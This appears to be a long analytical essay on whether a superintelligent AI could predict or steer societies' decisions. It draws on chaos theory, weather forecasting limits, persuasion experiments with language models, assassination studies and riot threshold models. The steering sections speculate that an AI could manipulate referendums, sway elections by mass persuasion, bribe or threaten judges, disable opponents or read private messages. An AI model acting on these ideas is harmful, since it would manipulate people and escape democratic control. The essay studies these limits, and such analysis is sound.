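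Risi et al. (2019) tested this on 1,952,029 cables that the US State Department and its embassies exchanged between 1973 and 1979. Decades later, official historians chose 1,723 of them, or 0.09%, for a published record of American foreign policy. The researchers used that selection as their measure of which cables had proved historically important.

Risi and colleagues measured what the diplomats had thought at the time by giving each cable a score based on 22 markings, such as how secret it was and whether it was meant for the president or secretary of state. As a rough stand-in for the ideal chronicler, they built a machine-learning model that used these markings, many other labels and the topics of the text. They trained it on the cables from 1973 to 1978 and tested it on those from 1979, of which the historians had chosen 168. The percentages in the table are calculated from the counts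 that Risi and colleagues report.

| 1979 cables | Diplomats' markings | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Cables picked as historic | 770 | 200 |
| Picks that the historians also chose | 17 | 27 |
| Share of picks that were right | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Share of the 168 historic cables found | 10% | 16% |

The diplomats' markings were mostly false alarms. Connelly told Scientific American that he sees in this "a kind of narcissism of the present". The model raised far fewer false alarms but still missed 141 of the 168 historic cables. Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was largely right.

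One of the cables the model rated lowest concerned a review of the policy against hiring gay people. It was unclassified and marked as administrative, and hardly any other cable in the collection dealt with the subject. Historians chose it because of what happened to gay rights afterwards. To recognize its importance in the 1970s, a modeler would have had to predict both the later events and the change in values that made people care about them. Later generations would similarly judge the importance of a promise to an AI. Whether humanity keeps the promise is a matter of fact, but it will depend on how much the promise matters to people whose values may have changed as much as American attitudes to gay people have since 1979.

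The results look worse than they are because historic cables are so rare. In a sample with equal numbers of historic and ordinary cables, even the diplomats' markings separated the two groups well. Any imperfect test produces more false alarms per success as its target becomes rarer, so the decline does not by itself show that history is unpredictable. A cable picked at random from 1979 had about a 0.05% chance of being historic, and the model's picks were right about 260 times as often.

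The historians' choices also depend partly on luck, since they would rarely print every cable about the same negotiation. Risi and colleagues read the model's 173 false alarms and found that 83 dealt with the same subjects as its correct picks. If those count as correct, 55% of the model's picks were right.

More importantly, the model was far from an ideal chronicler. It reduced each text to a mixture of 500 topics, which capt ​ures little of what the cables said. Its score is therefore a lower bound on how predictable historical importance is, and doesn't show that a better modeler would fail. Risi and colleagues did find sharply diminishing returns as they made their models more complex, which is what a low ceiling would produce, but only the most complex of those models used the text of the cables. Today's language models process text far better, but their training data includes how the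 1980s turned out. A fair repeat would require either training a model only on text written before 1980 or waiting several decades to see which of today's documents historians choose.

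## The view that a superintelligence could steer societies instead of predicting them

A commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay argued that intelligence is about acting so that the outcomes you want become likely however events turn out, and not mainly about predicting those events. The commenter used the weather as an example. Nobody can forecast it three weeks ahead, but people with umbrellas and roofs rarely need to. If this view is right, a superintelligence that could not predict a vote might still get the result it wanted.

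Pinball illustrates the difference. *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a companion to that essay, calculates that nobody could foresee the ball's path beyond about 12 bounces, and infers a limit on any player's skill. However, professional players do not try to foresee the bounces. As the companion essay itself describes, they catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a high-scoring ramp that leads back to the flippers, and repeat. According to the writer Gwern, professionals can play for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because of fatigue.

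Gwern adds that a controller can make up for poor predictions by acting quickly or forcefully. The hot gas in an experimental fusion reactor is so chaotic that it would escape within milliseconds, but fairly simple control systems hold it because they react even faster. Forceful measures can work even when they are slow. A government that cannot forecast hurricanes can stop subsidizing insurance for seaside houses, and a few decades later fewer people will live where hurricanes strike. Similarly, an AI facing an unpredictable referendum could try to change the wording of the question, the date of the vote, or how much depends on the result. If several forecasts would each come true once people believed them, it could announce the one it preferred.

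Steering still requires some prediction. AI Impacts points out that skilled action often depends on knowing what will follow from each available choice. A pinball player has to know where the ball will go when she hits it with the flipper, even if she can't predict where it will be after twelve bounces. She replaces one long forecast with many short ones, making each after she sees where the ball is.

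### How small nudges control chaos

One commenter suggested calling chaotic systems "steerable systems", because the sensitivity that ruins forecasts also lets a tiny push have a large effect. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, worked out a way to use this. A chaotic system never settles down, but it keeps passing close to patterns that would repeat forever if nothing disturbed them. These patterns are unstable, like a pencil standing on its point, so the system soon drifts away again. The method holds it in one of them:

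1. Record some measurable quantity over time. The controller does not need to know the equations that govern the system.
2. Find several repeating patterns in the record and choose the most useful one.
3. Estimate how fast deviations from that pattern grow, and how far the pattern shifts when you turn some available knob slightly.
4. Leave the system alone until it happens to come close to the pattern.
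5. Turn the knob just enough to bring the system back on the next round, then measure again and repeat.

The fifth step uses the instability itself to do the work. Suppose that deviations double every round, and that the system is 0.01 away from its balance point. If the controller does nothing, the deviation will be 0.02 after one round and 0.04 after two. Instead, the controller moves the balance point to 0.02, which leaves the system 0.01 short of it. That gap doubles to 0.02, and the system lands exactly where the balance point used to be. In this simple one-dimensional case the rule is

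p = λx ÷ ((λ − 1)g),

where p is the turn of the knob, x is the deviation, λ is the factor by which deviations grow each round, and g is how far the balance point moves per unit of the knob. With x = 0.01, λ = 2 and g = 1, p is 0.02.

Within months, experimenters used the method to hold a physical system in one pattern and switch it to another at will. Chaos helped, because small nudges barely change a system that already repeats one stable pattern.

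However, limiting the controller to smaller nudges means a longer wait, because the system has to come closer to the pattern before control can begin. Ott and colleagues show that, for small nudges, halving the largest permitted nudge more than doubles the average wait. Random disturbances can also knock the system out of the pattern and restart the wait, and if they do so often, the method is useless.

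The controller also has to be quick. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) deals with systems that change about as fast as anyone can measure them and respond. Its method calculates each correction one or more rounds in advance, so a controller that is too slow needs to forecast better.

The method shows that an unpredictable system can be controllable, but not that small nudges would control a society. Working out how a system responds to nudges requires observing it in nearly the same state repeatedly, and a country may hold a referendum on a given question only once. The method also holds a system only in patterns that it already visits, so an AI would probably need more than small nudges to make a society do something it had never come close to doing.

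### Losing contact and meeting resistance

Other commenters on Heninger and Johnson's essay replied that steering a chaotic system works only while the steering continues. If deviations double every round, an error of one millionth grows to about 1 after 20 rounds, so a system left alone soon drifts away from where it was steered. One commenter concluded that if an AI had to keep correcting a person's beliefs to control them, a retreat in nature might be enough to remove its influence. Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain might prevent precise, long-term control of a person, because manipulating people is harder when you cannot predict how they will respond.

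People also resist being steered. According to one argument in the same discussion, someone who can quickly notice and correct for attempts to steer them needs much less intelligence than whoever is steering. People can also make themselves harder to predict by deciding at random. Ancient Athens assigned jurors to courts by lot on the morning of the trial, so nobody knew in advance whom to bribe.

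A controller could respond by disabling whoever resists, or by setting up a system that keeps correcting itself after the controller is gone. Alfred Nobel died in 1896, for example, but the foundation his will created still awards his prizes. Most attempts to influence the distant future are less successful, and even a lasting institution may change its purpose. This suggests that a superintelligence could steer a society most reliably while it stays in contact with that society and is much more powerful than any opponent.

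### How far AI can shift opinions

Persuasion is one kind of steering that researchers can already measure. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that lasted nine minutes on average. In a typical version of the experiment, the chat moved them 9.4 points relative to people who had no such chat. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. People who talked to GPT-4o, one of the models, kept 36% to 42% of the shift a month later.

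Opinions about well-known politicians moved less. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. More than 5,800 people took part (*Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*). In the United States, chats of about six minutes moved opponents of the AI's candidate by two to four points out of 100, but hardly moved people who already agreed with the AI (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The shift among opponents was larger than political advertising usually achieves, and about a third of it remained a month later (*AI chatbots can persuade voters*).

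The same researchers tested 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure. Sceptics shifted by nearly 15 points, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. A vote on whether to keep a promise to an AI would probably resemble the ballot measure more than a presidential election, because few people would have a settled opinion about it.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuading. The debaters, who included four world champions, helped to choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Nobody told the participants whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The table shows how far each group moved participants' agreement with a policy, in points out of 100, compared with a non-political chat.

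| Human persuaders | Their effect | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won mostly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones and found them about equally persuasive.

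AI also changed what people did with small amounts of money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A chat with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while a chat with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked the participants again, usually about ten months after the policy chats. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. This fits the reply that influence fades when contact ends, although nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain it.

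Arguments tailored to each person have so far not worked much better than generic ones, although they should if steering depended on predicting individuals. In the 2025 British experiments, giving the AI personal information added 0.4 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. This supports the idea that an AI can influence people without predicting them in detail. But the models in the British experiments knew little more about a person than their initial opinion, their reasons for it and nine facts such as age and party. A superintelligence with years of someone's messages might tailor arguments much more effectively.

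It is hard to extrapolate from these models to a superintelligence. In the 2025 experiments, persuasion rose by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model. If that trend held far beyond the data, a millionfold increase would add only about 9.5 points per conversation. However, two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points because their developer trained them differently after the initial training, so computing power alone is a poor guide. There may also be psychological limits to how far anyone can move another person by talking.

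### From one answer to a collective decision

These experiments measure how much people's answers change after a conversation they were paid to have. According to Nature Asia (2025), the effects on voters may not carry over to real politics, partly because participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Outside an experiment, most people will not spend 15 minutes debating policy with a stranger, and opponents can use AI too. A ten-point shift on an agreement scale also does not mean that 10% of people change their vote.

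Still, a small effect on many people can change a result. Suppose 100 million people vote, and an AI talks to 10 million of them and persuades 3% of those to switch sides. That moves 300,000 votes and changes the margin by 0.6 points, which is enough to reverse a result of 50.2% to 49.8%. If the effect faded as it did in the British follow-up, and the conversations took place ten months before the vote, about 44,000 of the 300,000 votes would still be changed on election day.

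The AI would not need to know which voters it had persuaded. If voters changed sides independently, the number who switched would very probably be within about 1,000 of the expected 300,000. The law of large numbers would then make totals easier to steer as well as to predict. But the AI would have to know the average effect in advance, and voters would no longer respond independently if news of the campaign leaked and angered millions of them at once.

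Averages are much less useful when a few people decide. To win a case in a court of nine judges, an AI has to persuade five of them, and any of them may react badly to an argument that usually works. But it can give five people far more attention than five million, and it may be able to bribe or threaten them. An AI with enough power over a society could also ignore the court. None of the persuasion experiments measures this kind of power, and it could matter more than any improvement in the AI's arguments.

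### Decisions out of reach

If a society has promised something to a powerful AI, the AI can remind people of the promise, argue for keeping it and punish them for breaking it. It then has less need to predict whether they would have kept the promise if left alone.

Steering cannot replace prediction if the AI gives up its power in exchange for a later payment. When the payment is due, the AI may have no way to remind anyone of the deal or punish them for breaking it. It could try to leave behind a contract or an institution that enforces the deal, but it would have to predict how well that would last without its help.

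Steering is even less useful to the AI in Matolcsi's simulation proposal. The people who might reward that AI live in other possible futures, in which humans kept control, so it cannot speak to them, watch how they respond or correct its mistakes. It could force the humans under its own control to hand over planets, but it would learn very little from that about what a free civilization would choose. Anything it did before the two futures diverged might affect both, for instance by spreading the idea that people should honour such bargains, but after that it could only predict what humanity would have done.

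## How fast small errors grow, and whether they reach collective decisions

An AI that can only predict has to work from an imperfect picture of the present. How far ahead it can see depends on how fast small errors in that picture grow, and in a chaotic system they grow exponentially. An error that starts at size δ becomes

δ × e^(λt)

after a time t. Here λ is the growth rate, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. Let Δ be the size at which the error makes the forecast no better than the long-run average. Setting the expression equal to Δ and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

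T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The error doubles every 0.69/λ, so the formula counts how many doublings it takes to grow from δ to Δ. Suppose errors double every two days and the measurements become a million times more precise. A million is about 2²⁰, so the forecast extends by 20 doublings, or 40 days. Forecasting a full year further ahead would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times more precise.

A superintelligence could shrink the initial error, δ, by building better instruments. But the rate at which errors grow, λ, is a property of the system, so the AI could change it only by intervening in the system, as in chaos control.

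In *You can't predict a game of pinball*, Jeffrey Heninger calculates how fast small errors grow for a ball bouncing between three round disks. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm.

1. Shift the incoming ball sideways by a tiny distance d. It now hits the disk at a point where the surface faces a slightly different way. The angle differs by at least d/R.
2. A bounce doubles any such difference, so the ball leaves in a direction that differs by at least 2d/R.
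3. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, its path is at least 2Ld/R from where it would have been, which is five times d.

Each further bounce multiplies the error by five. If the error starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, it passes one centimetre at the twelfth bounce, when it reaches 2.4 cm (5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m). That is more than a disk's radius, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

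Heninger adds that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle stops anyone from locating the ball more precisely than an atom's width. This seems wrong for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the principle allows roughly ten million times more precision. But his conclusion barely changes, because the extra precision extends the prediction by only ten bounces.

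### A horizon that better measurements cannot extend

If errors grow exponentially at a fixed rate λ, better measurements always extend the prediction horizon, though slowly. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz described systems in which better measurements cannot extend it past a finite limit. In a turbulent fluid, large eddies contain progressively smaller ones, and the smaller eddies become unpredictable much faster. An error in the smallest eddies spreads to larger and larger ones, but it passes through the small sizes so quickly that the total time to reach the largest stays below a fixed limit, however small the initial error is.

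We can add up the times. In turbulence, the speed of an eddy is proportional to the cube root of its size. The time an eddy takes to turn over once is its size divided by its speed, so halving the size multiplies the turnover time by (1/2)^(2/3), or about 0.63. Suppose that an error in eddies of one size spoils the forecast for eddies twice as large within about one turnover of the larger ones. If the largest eddies turn over in a time τ, the error reaches them after

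T = τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + …) = τ ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7τ.

If the largest weather systems turned over in five days, for example, no forecast could reach beyond about two weeks. Measuring every eddy down to a thousandth of the largest size would let forecasts reach 99% of that limit. Measuring everything smaller, down to individual molecules, would add about three hours.

This limit is much stricter than the one in pinball, but it depends on the turnover times shrinking fast enough. If they hardly shrank with size, the terms of the sum would hardly shrink either, and the horizon could grow without end. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) recounts that later researchers judged Lorenz's model a good illustration of chaos but a poor way to calculate the atmosphere's actual limit. The model leaves out friction and the way storms draw energy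 from temperature differences. Lorenz later accepted the criticism.

### How far ahead weather forecasts could reach

The familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts is older than Lorenz's argument. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere, and they extrapolated a limit of about two weeks. Modern estimates are slightly longer. Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that cutting the starting errors of current forecasts tenfold would extend their skill to about 15 days in the mid-latitudes. Other researchers ran a detailed model twice from almost identical states, and the two runs stopped drifting apart after 17 days in the mid-latitudes and after more than 20 days in the tropics.

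Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a model that Google DeepMind trained on decades of past weather, to make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. They compared each forecast with the actual weather, adjusted the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this a few hundred times. The squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In a more precise version with 61 starting times, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33. The adjustments were about as large as the ordinary errors in weather data, so the new starting states were consistent with the data.

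However, nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because the method uses the weather of the following weeks to choose the starting state. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting states exist, and even that is uncertain. The method can adjust about 10.8 million numbers, so it may be cancelling GraphCast's own mistakes instead of correcting errors in the data. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, another machine-learned model, its error on the fourth day fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

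Such models may also get the growth of errors wrong. Selz and Craig found in 2023 that errors in Pangu-Weather double about once a day, much as they do in physics-based models. But Pangu-Weather lacks the much faster growth of small-scale errors that Lorenz's argument relies on. A model without that growth could make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Vonich and Hakim reply that their forecasts matched the real weather, not just another run of the model. They suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather systems.

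Vonich and Hakim now say it is unclear whether their 30-day result reveals a longer natural limit. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state alone and used hindsight to adjust GraphCast itself. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting state. With enough hindsight, then, adjusting one source of error can compensate for another. When they accepted changes to the starting state only if these also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, GraphCast's error fell by 31% instead of 79%.

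The two-week limit is therefore an estimate, and it may be too short. But the higher estimate is only about a month. A superintelligence forecasting a vote 50 years away could not predict the weather on polling day under either estimate.

### From atoms to people

Some of these errors affect who is born. Which sperm fertilizes an egg depends on tiny differences in timing, and whether an evening is wet or dry changes that timing across a whole city. A disturbance too small for anyone to measure could change the weather within weeks, and nearly everyone conceived after that would be a different person. So no modeler could know which individuals will be voting in 50 years.

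A superintelligence might not need to predict which children will be born to predict how a generation will vote, because a different set of children with the same parents and schools could grow up to vote in much the same proportions. Whether such differences cancel out or lead to further differences depends on how people influence one another.

Errors could also start inside the brain. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews the evidence on chaos at each scale from atoms to societies. The random motion of atoms can affect what a person does only if every scale in between amplifies it, because a scale that is not chaotic averages out the randomness below it.

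Evidence for chaos in the nervous system is mixed at every level. Single neurons can fire steadily, in a regular rhythm or chaotically. In one group of connected neurons from guinea pigs, errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. A retina responded the same way to each flash of light when there were fewer than nine flashes a second, but its response became chaotic above 15. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic, but it settles into a regular rhythm when the rabbit meets a smell it knows.

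Researchers disagree about whether the normal electrical activity of the whole brain is chaotic or just noisy. Epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, and errors in predicting them double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. By the horizon formula, measuring the brain a million times more precisely during a seizure would extend the forecast by about eight seconds.

AI Impacts concludes that nobody could completely predict a human brain. This is probably right about the detailed firing of neurons, but it applies much less to decisions. If a man has voted for the same party for 30 years, we can predict his next vote with some confidence, even though his brain activity may be unpredictable a few seconds ahead. People remember their own names through decades of neural noise, so brains must be able to protect some information from it. Promises, contracts and laws give groups similar protection. A borrower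 makes the same mortgage payment whatever his mood that month, because the contract was designed to keep his moods from affecting it.

The review contains little about societies as a whole. Traffic flow can be chaotic, and there is some evidence of chaos in financial markets. AI Impacts is sceptical of the market evidence, because anyone who found a pattern in prices would trade on it until it disappeared.

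### Players who never settle down

Chaos could also arise between people, even if every individual followed simple rules. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated two players who play the same game over and over, each with 50 possible moves. They drew the payoffs at random and then kept them fixed. Each player has a score Q for every move and updates it at each step:

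new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + the move's average payoff against the opponent's current strategy.

The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(βQ). A high α means players forget quickly, and a high β means they strongly favour moves that have worked before. Experimental economists have found that rules of this type describe fairly well how people learn in games.

In some of the games both players settled on a fixed strategy, but in others they never did, and tiny differences in their starting strategies grew exponentially. This chaos was likely when the players' payoffs were unrelated and both had long memories. Players were most likely to settle when one's gain was the other's loss and both forgot quickly. In the chaotic games, a player could hardly ever use a move for a long time and then suddenly favour it. Often so many variables were changing at once that, according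 to Galla and Farmer, no reasonable amount of past data would have let a player predict the opponent.

Games with more players seem more prone to chaos. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, calculated that the range of settings in which players settle down shrinks to zero as the number of players grows. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) reports that chaos can occur even when two players have only two moves each.

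If voters, parties and governments adapt to each other in this way, a modeler could know every rule they follow and still have a short horizon. But there are several reasons to doubt that most collective decisions work like this:

- **The payoffs are random.** People often design institutions so that everybody gains from settling down. Once a country drives on the right, nobody gains by experimenting with the left.
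- **The players cannot talk.** Two real people who noticed that they were chasing each other in circles could make an agreement.
- **The evidence from real people is thin.** The learning rates that fit experiments are in or near the chaotic range, as Galla and Farmer point out, but they vary widely between games, and the people in those experiments had only a few moves to choose from.
- **Many decisions happen once.** A referendum on whether to pay an AI gives voters no earlier rounds to learn from.

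Galla and Farmer think financial markets are the most likely real example of this chaos, because traders have a vast number of possible moves. Payoffs in the chaotic games also alternated between quiet periods and bursts of large swings, as price changes do. An arms race or a long trade dispute might be similar, because each side keeps adjusting to the other for years.

### Bullets that hit and bullets that miss

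AI Impacts leaves it to historians to argue about whether one person can have a lasting effect on history, but the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found a way to test it. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2009) compares what happened after successful and failed assassination attempts on all world leaders from 1875 to 2004. Comparing countries with and without attempts would be less reliable, because they differ in many other ways. Once an attempt is under way, whether it succeeds is largely luck. In November 1939, for example, a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after Adolf Hitler had left. He had cut his speech short to catch a train, because fog threatened to ground his plane.

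Jones and Olken found that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an assassin killed its autocrat than after a failed attempt. The shift tended to last. Assassinations also affected the intensity of small conflicts. A difference of a few centimetres in a bullet's path can therefore change how a country is governed, and no modeler could foresee it years ahead.

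The effect on a forecaster's score is small. Suppose an attempt on a dictator's life has an even chance of success. A modeler who cannot foresee the result has to give a probability halfway between those for success and failure, which will be 6.5 percentage points too high or too low. This adds 0.065², or about 0.004, to the modeler's average Brier score, compared with the 0.25 for always answering 0.5. It would take about 60 independent pieces of luck of this size to make a settled question as uncertain as a coin toss. Few accidents matter as much as the death of a dictator, but a country will have a great many smaller ones in 50 years.

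Luck matters most when a few people decide by a narrow margin. US Supreme Court Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg died in September 2020, four months before control of the presidency and the Senate passed from Republicans to Democrats. Her successor was one of the five justices who voted in 2022 to end the constitutional right to abortion, which the Court had recognized since 1973. If Ginsburg had lived until the following spring, that right would probably have survived.

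These cases show contingency, where a small event at a particular moment decides something large, but not chaos, where small differences keep growing at all times. A society can be full of contingency without being chaotic, and it would then be easier to forecast than a chaotic one. A modeler in 2019 could not have known when Ginsburg would die, but could have seen that the court's position on abortion might depend on the timing, and used her age and health to estimate the odds. In a chaotic society, almost any detail could matter, far too many to list.

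The effects of an accident can also fade. The atomic bombs killed a large share of the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, but within about 30 years both cities had returned to their prewar path of population growth. Geography and economic incentives drove the recovery. If similar forces act on laws and promises, many accidents will make little difference in the long run.

### What is left beyond the horizon

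A modeler can still use long-run averages to predict decisions beyond its forecasting horizon. If societies keep 95% of promises of a certain kind, it can give a new promise of that kind a 95% chance of being kept without knowing anything about what will happen before the promise comes due.

But Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems even the average is unpredictable. The statistics may drift unpredictably. A system may also have several modes of behaviour, each with different statistics, and a small difference at the start may determine which mode it ends up in. Societies could easily be like this. Democracies and dictatorships probably keep different kinds of promises, and the assassination results suggest that chance sometimes determines which one a country becomes. A modeler could average over the possibilities if it knew how likely each one was, but there are no past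 cases to count for the civilization in Matolcsi's bargain, which would own much of the universe.

Nobody has measured λ for a society. The most direct method would be to run a detailed simulation of a society twice from nearly identical states and measure how fast the two runs diverge. As with Pangu-Weather, though, the result might reflect the simulation more than the world.

One could also follow Jones and Olken's countries for much longer, or do the same for places where a handful of votes decided an election. If the average difference between the two groups faded over 20 years, this would suggest that something pulls societies back towards the path they would otherwise have taken. But this method can miss chaos. If killing a leader pushed some countries towards democracy and others away from it, the average difference might be zero even though every country's history had changed greatly.

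A better test would be to make thousands of forecasts of collective decisions over different lengths of time, using data of different precision, and measure how much further ahead the forecasts beat the base rate each time the data become ten times more precise. If every tenfold improvement adds the same number of months, errors are growing exponentially, and dividing 2.3 (the natural logarithm of ten) by that number gives λ per month. If each improvement adds less time than the one before, societies have a fixed horizon of the kind Lorenz described. If each one multiplies the horizon, errors are growing much more slowly than in chaos, and a superintelligence with better data could predict much further ahead than we can. The test would work only if the forecasting model's own errors were small enough not to hide the pattern. Vonich and Hakim could not fully separate errors in the model from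 errors in the data even for the weather, where they had a complete record for every six hours.

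## Whether individual differences cancel out or cascade

Individual quirks cancel out in a large total only if people choose independently, but in practice people watch one another. In a cascade, each person's choice depends on earlier choices, so one person's quirk can spread to thousands of others instead of averaging out.

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before he joins. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which makes two rioters, enough for the person with threshold 2 to join, and so on until all 100 people are rioting.

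Now suppose that the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. Someone breaks the window as before, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one person. The change raises the average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51, which no survey of the crowd's mood would detect, but it prevents the crowd from wrecking the square.

The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of the crowd whose thresholds are x or lower. If a share r of the crowd is rioting now, the share rioting a moment later will be F(r), and the riot stops growing when

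F(r) = r.

To find that point, a modeler needs the whole distribution of thresholds, because the average doesn't show gaps that can stop the riot. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people rioted when the standard deviation was just under 12.2, and nearly everyone did when it was just over 12.2.

Even a modeler who knew the distribution of thresholds for a whole city could not say what a particular crowd would do. Suppose thresholds in the city are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and 100 random residents gather. There is a 37% chance that nobody has a threshold of 0%, so nothing happens. There is another 14% chance that one person starts rioting but nobody has the 1% threshold needed to follow. About half the time, then, the crowd will produce at most one rioter, depending on who gathers. Friendships complicate prediction further. When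 Granovetter's team let friends count for more than strangers, the original crowd, in which all 100 people had rioted, usually produced only one rioter.

### Why a little randomness can help

Granovetter's first crowd is unusually fragile, because each person waits for exactly one other. Real people do not follow their thresholds so precisely. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let each person join with the probability

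p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.2(T − L))),

where T is the person's threshold and L is the percentage of the crowd already rioting. Someone far from his threshold behaves almost exactly as before, but someone close to it might go either way. In the crowd where nobody has a threshold of 1, two people have a threshold of 2. When they see one rioter, each joins with a probability of 45%, so there is about a 70% chance that at least one of them does. The gap no longer stops the riot for long.

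Macy and Evtushenko simulated many crowds of 100, drawing people's thresholds from the bell curve that Granovetter had found unstable. When people followed their thresholds exactly, almost everyone rioted in a quarter of the crowds, and the riot didn't spread that far in the rest. When people sometimes deviated, every crowd was rioting within 25 rounds. Crowds of 1,000 took only 10 rounds, while crowds of 10 remained hard to predict. Unpredictable individuals can therefore make a large group more predictable, because when a riot stalls just short of the next person's threshold, somebody will eventually join anyway.

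Randomness can also cause unexpected riots. Some simulated crowds had too few instigators to start a riot if everyone followed their thresholds. With a little randomness, a chance act sometimes started one. Macy and Evtushenko suggest this may explain the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

Their result also depends on people being able to try again. A simulated rioter who joins too early can drop out and rejoin later without being punished, but a real dissident who marches too early may go to prison, and his neighbours may become more cautious when they hear about it. So randomness probably does less to make real revolutions predictable than it does in the simulation.

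### Thresholds that nobody can see

The economist Timur Kuran argues that revolutions surprise nearly everyone because people who dislike their government often pretend to support it, which he calls preference falsification. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989) assumes that each person weighs the rewards and punishments that follow from what others think he supports against the discomfort of pretending. As the opposition appears to grow, he gains less by appearing loyal. The point at which he switches sides is his threshold. People who hate the government most tend to switch first, because they find pretending most uncomfortable.

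A government can look secure when it is close to collapse. In September 1977 a CIA study judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, but he fled the country 16 months later. In the spring of 1978 even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates that the Shah would survive the unrest. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April.

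Such a revolution looks inevitable afterwards because, once the government has fallen, people reveal the grievances they had hidden, which gives historians many possible causes to cite. Kuran thinks more revolutionary surprises are certain to come (Kuran (1995), *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises*).

He told Persuasion that if people's preferences were written on their foreheads, we would easily see that a crowd was about to topple the Russian monarchy. This seems too optimistic. Two people who hate a government equally may differ greatly in how much they fear prison, so we cannot infer their thresholds from their preferences. In Granovetter's example, misjudging one person's threshold by one is enough to ruin the forecast.

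A superintelligence that could read everyone's private messages could still measure the gap between what people say in public and what they tell their friends, and see who influences whom. It might be able to tell that a government was in danger even if it could not predict when the government would fall.

East Germany shows how far such knowledge can fall short. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and even more informers. They opened letters and tapped telephones, and in 1989 they reported widespread discontent. On 31 August that year the head of the Stasi, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether an uprising like the one in 1953 was about to break out. One of them assured him that it was not, ten weeks before the Berlin Wall fell.

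A superintelligence would interpret the letters better than Mielke's officers did, but the letters would lack some of the facts it needed. Someone who has never watched 70,000 people march past armed police does not know whether he would join them. Granovetter stresses that a person's threshold depends on the situation and can change from one riot to the next. People who know somebody is reading their messages will also start hiding their opinions in them.

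The modeler would have to estimate thresholds from other facts about people, and one early attempt suggests that this can work. Granovetter describes a study by David Dozier of when women in 23 Korean villages began to use family planning. Dozier took each woman's threshold to be the number who had started before her. He worked out how thresholds varied with facts about the women in 18 villages, then used this to predict what happened in the other five. His predictions were worse than those from ordinary statistics when those facts explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half, with many almost perfectly accurate.

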